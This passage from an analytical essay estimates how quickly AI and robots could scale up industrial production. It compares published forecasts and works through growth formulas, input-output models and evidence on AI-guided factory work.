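Some planning tools already make individual tasks about ten times faster, but the whole process speeds up much less. Kahn (2025), in *Can AI help America make stuff again?*, describes MSP Manufacturing, which makes aircraft parts in Indiana. Programming a cutting machine to make one of its simpler parts used to take 90 minutes. AI software from the British company CloudNC does it in 7, about 13 times as fast, but a person then spends 15 minutes refining the result, so the whole task is only about four times as fast as before. MSP has also delivered some rush orders in under two or three weeks, which it wouldn't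 have attempted before.

Before launching a new model, BMW checks that the car won't hit anything on its way through the plant. Staff used to guide a real car body along the lines, often over several weekends, and sometimes had to empty and clean the paint shop's dipping tanks first. A simulation now does the check in three days instead of almost four weeks, according to Schmerbeck in *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*. But BMW expects its virtual factory to cut production planning costs by at most 30%.

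The evidence on guiding workers is weaker. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026) reviews studies in which AR guidance reduced time and errors in assembly and maintenance compared with paper or on-screen instructions. Training with AR improved people's results by about 0.6 standard deviations. If that carried over directly to output, the studies Forethought uses would imply a gain of 12% to 18%, far short of a doubling. Most of the AR studies were small laboratory experiments, and few measured the output of a whole production line.

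Individual results also conflict. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 nurses worked faster with AR than with a paper manual, but with no significant difference in errors. *Effectiveness of machining equipment user guides* (2025) cites a study in which people using a tablet-based tool made fewer errors but took longer to assemble parts.

Surgical training gives some idea of what guidance can teach. According to the review *Augmented Reality in Surgical Training*, Wolf and colleagues tested AR instructions for connecting a patient to a machine that adds oxygen to the blood. In the more complex procedure, trainees made 18 errors from lack of knowledge with AR and 53 without it, but they made the same number of handling errors either way. In another study, trainees made 0.18 errors per task when AR marked the right spot in their view,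 and 1.94 when they had only spoken instructions. A headset could probably show an untrained worker which screw to turn, but it might not help much with fitting a tiny gear into a robot's finger.

AI can already track an assembly and advise the person doing it. *ProcAgent* (2026) describes a system that does this on a single small computer. The system improved how closely people followed the procedure by 33 percentage points over a simpler version. But it has trouble when something blocks the camera's view, its image analysis is slow, and it can't go back to correct a step it has recorded as complete.

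Preparing the instructions is also getting easier. *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (2026) presents software that produced a usable guide from one recording of an expert taking a workstation apart. The software can't yet detect mistakes in real time. A new robot design would have no experts to record until someone had built a few of the robots, so AI would have to work out the first instructions itself.

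In office work, AI often helps the least skilled people most. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Gálvez and Lombardi, 2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem, some with an AI assistant. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained the most. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a study in which AI raised the productivity of customer support workers by 14% on average and 34% for novices. These gains are well below Forethought's doubling, but they come from AI much weaker than the argument assumes.

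Hadrian, an American company that makes aerospace and defence parts, may be the closest thing to AI-directed labour in a working factory. More than 100 technicians there work with AI-driven production cells, and many had little or no experience when they joined. Hadrian's *The Future of American Production* claims the company's software trains technicians in 30 days or less. Learning to program such machines without AI usually takes years.

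But people still do much of the training at Hadrian. According to American Compass' *Case Study*, the company employs 11 full-time training staff, about one for every ten technicians, and new workers take classes in measuring and reading blueprints. In 2025 it hired 45 technicians from 893 applicants, and companies that needed millions of workers couldn't be so selective. Hadrian's trainers also find it harder to instil good working habits than to teach people to operate machines, and an AI coach might not solve that problem.

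Using workers only to carry out an AI's instructions could also waste what they know. NUMMI's teams, for example, documented their own tasks and met to solve problems. An AI with enough cameras and sensors might notice the same problems, but workers can feel a stiff screw or a loose bearing that a camera would miss. *From Automation to Augmentation* argues that AI adds more when workers can question its advice and help it improve.

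### Shortening the physical steps

AI could also shorten the physical steps or run more of them in parallel. It could design a robot with fewer bolts, choose pressed gears over machined ones, or order three versions of a mould before deciding which to use. Engineers could test a thousand joints at once instead of a hundred. BMW's collision check is a small example of software replacing weeks of physical work.

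Much of the time that seems to go into physical work is spent waiting. CloudNC's co-founder Theo Saville got the idea for the company as a student, when he learned that metal parts for a student-built submarine would take ten weeks to arrive. A suitable machine stood idle in his university's workshop, but staff told him he needed five years of training to use it. AI that could find and program idle machines could eliminate many such delays, though in a mass conversion the most useful machines would already be busy.

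If AI makes the physical steps *p* times faster, the formula becomes

*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*)/*p* + *f*/*k*).

With an *f* of 0.6 and a *k* of 10, making the physical steps 1.5 times faster raises the total speedup from 2.2 to 3.1, enough to cut three years to one. The fivefold speedup in *AI 2027* would require making the physical steps almost three times faster, which seems much harder for a company's first conversion.

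Learning from failures is probably the hardest step for AI to speed up. If a fault affects one robot in 1,000 and a plant makes 400 a week, the fault appears about once every two and a half weeks. AI might diagnose the first case in minutes, but if it needs three cases to see the pattern, that takes nearly two months from the start of production. Testing more joints in parallel reveals rare faults sooner, but it doesn't make slow wear show up any faster.

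Existing records may not help much either. According to Kahn, factories rarely share data on how they make parts, and almost none record the methods that failed. CloudNC runs its own 15-person factory partly to collect such data. AI would similarly have to learn much of what it needs to know about robot production by making robots.

AI may increase the number of plants that can convert at once more than it speeds up each conversion. MSP had about three programmers, who were a bottleneck even in a small company. Experienced managers would be scarce in a mass conversion, as they were in the war, but a company could copy an AI that had learned from the first conversion to every later plant on the same day. If one conversion took nine months, a hundred at once could also take nine months, if toolmakers and parts suppliers could serve them all.

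## From robots per year to a lag in years

To turn a forecast of yearly robot output into a forecast of the lag, a forecaster has to decide when to start counting, how many robots in use would be enough, and whether early robots help build later ones. These choices partly explain why some people expect a robot workforce within a year and others expect it to take decades.

### When the clock starts and stops

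The lag starts when AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, but most published forecasts start later. Shulman, in the interview with Patel, starts after AI has automated its own research and become superintelligent. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also starts from superintelligence. Denain and Rivière start when demand for robots surges because robots can now do most manual tasks.

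Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, starts his argument from a working robot prototype with all the physical abilities of a person. He makes it in a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does start from human-level AI. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because doing every remote job already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. If he is right, the lag measured from human-level AI is nearly the same as the lag measured from the surge in demand for robots. If robot control comes later than human-level AI, the lag from human-level AI is longer.

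The lag ends when robots can do most of industry's physical work. If industry employs about 800 million people worldwide, robots would have to do the work of at least 400 million of them. That would take about 100 million robots that work nonstop at human speed, or nearly 300 million that work at half speed for 16 hours a day. A stock of 250 million is therefore a reasonable target for rough calculations.

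Cotra considers a much later end point, when AI could survive and expand without any human help, running its own mines, power plants and chip factories. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Most of industry could run on robots long before then, because people could still do the remaining tasks.

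### A thousandfold increase in output

World output of humanoids should pass 100,000 a year in 2026 or 2027, depending on whose count is right. Reaching 100 million a year would then take a thousandfold increase. If output grows by a constant annual multiplier *m*, the time in years is

*t* = ln 1,000 ÷ ln *m*.

Robots in use trail behind. If each robot lasts three years, as Todd assumes, and output has grown smoothly to a rate of *R* a year, the number in use is

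*N* = *R* × (1 − *m*⁻³) ÷ ln *m*.

The table shows the results of both formulas. The last column gives the total time until 250 million robots are in use, assuming that output stops growing at 100 million a year.

| Annual multiplier | Years to 100 million a year | Robots in use by then | Years to 250 million in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 26.3 | 208 million | 27.2 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 126 million | 11.6 |
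| 2.8 | 6.7 | 93 million | 8.5 |
| 4.47 | 4.6 | 66 million | 6.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 43 million | 5.1 |

Todd says many large companies have sustained a rate of 1.3. The multipliers 2.8 and 4.47 come from American fighter and tank production in the Second World War. Kokotajlo guesses tenfold growth for the first years of a similar effort.

The faster annual output grows, the further the number of robots in use lags behind it, because output in earlier years was so much smaller. If output grew tenfold each year, the world would be making 100 million robots a year after three years but would have only 43 million in use, about 90% of them less than a year old.

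Assuming constant growth is also optimistic, since wartime multipliers fell as output rose. If output grew tenfold in the first year, fivefold in the second and threefold in the third, then doubled each year, it would take 5.7 years instead of three to reach 100 million robots a year. Manufacturers would also need time to convert or build the first factories before this growth could start.

How long each robot lasts matters as much in the long run. By building 100 million robots a year, manufacturers could maintain a stock of 300 million if each lasted three years, but only 100 million if each lasted one year. If each lasted a week, fewer than 2 million would be working at any time.

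### The forecasts compared

The forecasts measure different things, so the table lists the starting point and result of each.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Result | Time | Who manages production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, interviewed by Patel in 2023 | after superintelligence | robots do more physical work than people | under 1 year | AI |
| Kokotajlo, commenting on Todd's estimate | superintelligence | 1 billion a year | about 1 year | AI |
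| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | superintelligence | 1 million a month | about 1 year | AI |
| Todd, 2025 | robots able to do many physical jobs | 1 billion a year | perhaps under 5 years | people |
| Binder, 2026 | human-level AI | tens of millions of robots | a few years | AI, but not superintelligence |
| Denain and Rivière, 2026 | surge in demand | 1.5–3 million a year "clearly achievable", 5–10 million plausible | 3 years | people |
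| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | working prototype | 100 million to 1 billion in use | 10–20 years | not specified |

Shulman's forecast is the fastest, but it is unclear whether his "less than a year" includes converting the car plants. Matching 4 billion people would take about a billion robots working around the clock, which is a full year's output at the rate he gives for a converted car industry. Robots could overtake people in under a year only if he starts counting after most of the conversion is done, or if production quickly grows far beyond the size of the car industry. He later describes an industry ten times that size, making 10 billion robots a year.

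Kokotajlo's two forecasts differ by a factor of about 80. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. By the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligence, these zones make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. In his comment to Todd, Kokotajlo guessed that after the same interval, production would be a billion robots a year. He could more easily imagine production going faster than that than going slower, though he noted that he might be biased.

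Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid output is about 200,000 a year when demand surges at the end of 2027. They apply the range of wartime accelerations for three years, which gives 10 million to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. They then lower this range because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, and suppliers of reducers would need time to expand. They think output would exceed 15 million a year only if things went unusually well, and probably only if the robots had simple hands.

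Their estimate covers far too few robots for a robot workforce, but it can be extended. If output reached 5 million to 10 million robots a year three years after the surge began and then grew 2.8-fold annually, it would pass 100 million a year between years five and six. About 250 million robots would be in use after seven or eight years. If output instead started from their more cautious 1.5 million to 3 million and doubled each year, reaching 250 million would take 10 or 11 years. These figures leave out any help from superintelligent AI or from the robots themselves.

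### Why Lee expects 10 to 20 years

Lee bases his forecast largely on the slow spread of earlier robots. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small pavement robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from common. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back, since the hardware needed no breakthrough. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also has working technology but still needs years to build vehicles and get permission to operate in more places.

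Neither case is much like a factory robot. A lunch delivery earns little, while Todd expects profit margins of 90% or more on the first robots that can replace workers. A robot inside a factory also doesn't need a city's permission to share the road. The Starship example is therefore better evidence about products that earn little than about products every manufacturer wants.

Lee's point about repairs is stronger. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, while a person can work for decades. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth buying. Lee agrees with Cotra that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is growing. But he thinks nobody can forecast durability that way, just as nobody could predict how long Waymo's software would take to go from handling 99% of situations to 99.99%.

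He also doubts that today's robots can match human hands, which sense touch in great detail and heal after a cut. This is a reason to expect a long wait for a working prototype, but it doesn't support his estimate of 10 to 20 years, which starts once the prototype exists. A forecast that starts from human-level AI would have to add the two periods, unless AI helped engineers finish the prototype and scale up production faster.

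Lee names evidence that would change his mind, including rapid growth in the number of humanoids and clear progress on their cost and ease of repair. He thinks cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands, if companies redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. The number of humanoids has grown quickly, but most of them don't do industrial work, and Tesla is still trying to make its robots last longer than a month.

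### How many robots could start the growth

Robots could begin to speed up their own production long before there were 250 million of them. Forethought expects companies to use many of the first capable robots to make more robots, because that work would be very valuable. The important number is then how many robots are needed to staff the robot industry and its suppliers.

By Denain and Rivière's staffing estimates, assembling 200 million robots a year would take at most 2.4 million workers. About 600,000 robots working nonstop at human speed could do the same work. If suppliers needed ten times as many workers as assembly plants, fewer than 7 million such robots could run the whole industry.

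The world might have that many robots quite soon. If output grew smoothly to the 5 to 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière find plausible after three years, about 4 to 7 million robots would be in use by then. They expect a slow first year, so the total would be lower, but still in the millions.

These robots would speed up production only if labour were holding it back. Todd told a reader that he didn't expect a large effect at first, because companies could still hire from a huge pool of human workers. A million robots in a gear factory wouldn't produce more gears if every grinding machine were already busy. But they could build more grinding machines, work night shifts and put up new factories around the clock. The first millions of robots would therefore be most useful in machine building and construction, if they could do skilled work there.

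### Doubling times from factories and robots

If robots and automated factories can build more of themselves, their doubling time becomes more important than the capacity of the old car plants. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that doubling would initially take about a year.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers' output was worth about half as much as the physical capital they used. If all of that output were new factories and machines, capital would double in about two years. The calculation ignores the cost of labour, but Forethought thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for this. It expects better management by AI to make growth another two to four times faster, so that capital doubles in a year or less.

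The other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation, with a robot earning its employer $250,000 a year. The paper treats self-financed growth as a soft lower limit, since outside investors would also put money into robots until the market was saturated.

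A robot can earn back its price in much less time than the industry needs to double its output. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the industry doubled every year, each year's robots would have to cover the full cost of a new factory, about ten times as much. Shulman makes the same correction in the interview with Patel, but he thinks larger production runs, better technology and AI labour could cut other costs enough to offset the added factory cost, leaving a doubling time of well under a year. He doesn't derive those savings from any real factory.

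Forethought is less certain than the two calculations suggest. Its main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high, so a two-year doubling time has good precedents, and more of them than a one-year doubling time.

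Kokotajlo and colleagues support a doubling time of about a year by comparing a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant probably weighs less than a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. The comparison has the same weakness as the tonnage estimate of robot output, and it also leaves out the suppliers' factories. In their scenario, the robot economy grows even faster at first because it can buy materials and old equipment from the human economy.

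### Binder's input-output analysis

Binder has done the most detailed work on how fast an automated economy could grow. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy described this way can grow.

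*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series, divides output into four uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx* + *c*.

Here *x* is the yearly output of each industry, *Ax* is what industries use up in production, *Dx* is what replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, and *c* is household consumption. *B* is the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so *gBx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. The fastest possible growth rate is the highest *g* the economy can sustain when *c* is zero.

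Suppose, for example, that for each dollar of output, a single industry needs 70 cents of capital and uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment. The remaining 40 cents can buy new capital, so the industry grows at 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57 a year and doubles in about 15 months.

Binder's full calculation covers about 400 industries. It holds technology fixed at 2017 methods and replaces workers with $30,000 robots and computers. The table shows his results when plants run around the clock except for realistic downtime. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

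| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1.1% in the United States today, and construction nearly 20%. This fits the evidence that grinding machines and other factory equipment would be harder to expand than robot assembly. Robots' small share of output also explains why expensive robots would slow growth but not stop it. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's rates of factory use.

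Today's economy would take years to reach this composition. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change across 71 industries, keeping household consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity production takes about four years to double at current rates of factory use. Running plants around the clock shortens this to 2.4 years, but typical construction delays bring it back to about four. The number of robots reaches about 20 million around the fourth year and, with plants running around the clock, hundreds of millions by the eighth.

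Binder also tested how much reusing existing buildings and equipment would help. Even with unrealistically efficient reuse, electricity production doubled only a few months sooner. Most existing capital is either already used to make things people need or, like housing, of little use for building factories. This is evidence against conversion greatly speeding up the growth of the whole economy. It is weaker evidence about the first robots, because the test measured electricity production, and a converted car plant could still help the robot industry get started.

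The model treats all machinery as one product, so it can't represent a shortage of reducers. It also assumes that capable robots exist from the start and that a planner directs investment as efficiently as possible. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder commented that the analysis shows that such growth is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood".

In May 2026, Binder used more realistic costs for robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he let producers adapt their methods to cheap labour, for example by using cheaper machines that wear out sooner and by doing without offices. This shortened the doubling time to between four and eight months. He calls several of these gains uncertain, and in his August essay for general readers he returned to a doubling time of roughly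 a year.

At such speeds, construction delays become more important. If capital produces new capital at a rate *a*, but each new piece takes *d* years to start working, growth settles at the rate that satisfies

*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gd*).

With a delay of six months, raising *a* from 1 to 2 increases the growth rate from 0.70 to only 1.13. The doubling time falls from 12 months to about 7, whereas with no delay it would halve. Better machines and management would therefore help less and less unless companies also learned to build factories faster.

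### Drexler's objection to humanoids

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* (AI Prospects) that counting humanoids may be the wrong way to measure progress towards an automated economy. He considers humanoids too expensive, clumsy and slow for mass production, where factories can break a task into simple motions and repeat each one millions of times.

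Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each build one product at a time, or the product could pass along a chain of 1,000 simple machines that each make one motion. If the machines and robots moved at the same speed, both arrangements would produce the same amount. But Drexler thinks a simple machine might work ten times as fast and cost a hundredth as much, so the chain would produce 1,000 times as much for the same money.

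His figures are illustrative, but factories already make bolts, bottles and circuit boards this way. The hard part is designing, building and adjusting the 1,000 machines. Drexler expects AI to make this much cheaper by designing products and production machinery together. General-purpose robots could help assemble the special machines, but he considers that less important because a factory needs to do it only occasionally.

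Relying on specialised machines could make the lag shorter or longer. The economy might need far fewer than 250 million humanoids, and it could automate much of its production before anyone solved the problem of robot hands. But companies would have to develop different equipment for thousands of products, and some of it would soon be obsolete, as in phone assembly. Cheap design by AI would ease that problem, though each machine would still take time to build and test.

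The objection weakens the argument for conversion more than it weakens forecasts of fast growth. Binder agrees that most robots needn't look human, and says he uses humanoids as a conservative case. Forethought expects many humanoids at first, because existing equipment suits human bodies. It expects more specialised machines later. If Drexler is right, the most useful plants to convert may be those that can make factory machinery, even if they never assemble a robot.

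### Which disagreements are about AI

Todd disagrees with Denain and Rivière about manufacturing. Neither main estimate includes help from AI or the robots themselves. To get from 10 million robots a year after three years to a billion after five, output would have to grow tenfold in each of the two years between. Todd's figure is much higher because he takes the capacity of car plants as the main limit, while Denain and Rivière also count reducers and the time suppliers need to expand. When Todd leaves out car plants and assumes output doubles each year from 10,000, he gets 17 years.

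By contrast, *AI 2027* and Denain and Rivière differ mainly over how much AI could speed up conversion. *AI 2027* has production reaching 12 million robots a year, only slightly above the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible, but in about one year instead of three. The time saved depends on how much faster AI could make each conversion and how many it could run at once. Forecasts of a billion robots a year soon after superintelligence combine this optimism about AI with Todd's optimism about factories.

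Cotra and Lee disagree about both. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because their control is poor, while Lee thinks their bodies also fall short. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and, more recently, to perform surgery. This supports Cotra on dexterity, since it shows that machines can do skilled work under good control. But those machines are expensive and carefully maintained, so they don't settle Lee's doubts about cost and durability.

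The last few tasks that robots can't do are another source of disagreement. Binder argues that they would barely matter at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Cotra makes a similar suggestion, and Lee replies that such tasks are scattered all over the world. A factory worker who loses a job in Ohio can't easily take one at a mine in Chile. Even so, most of industry's physical work could be automated while millions of people still did the rest. That would be enough to end the lag, but not to make AI self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.
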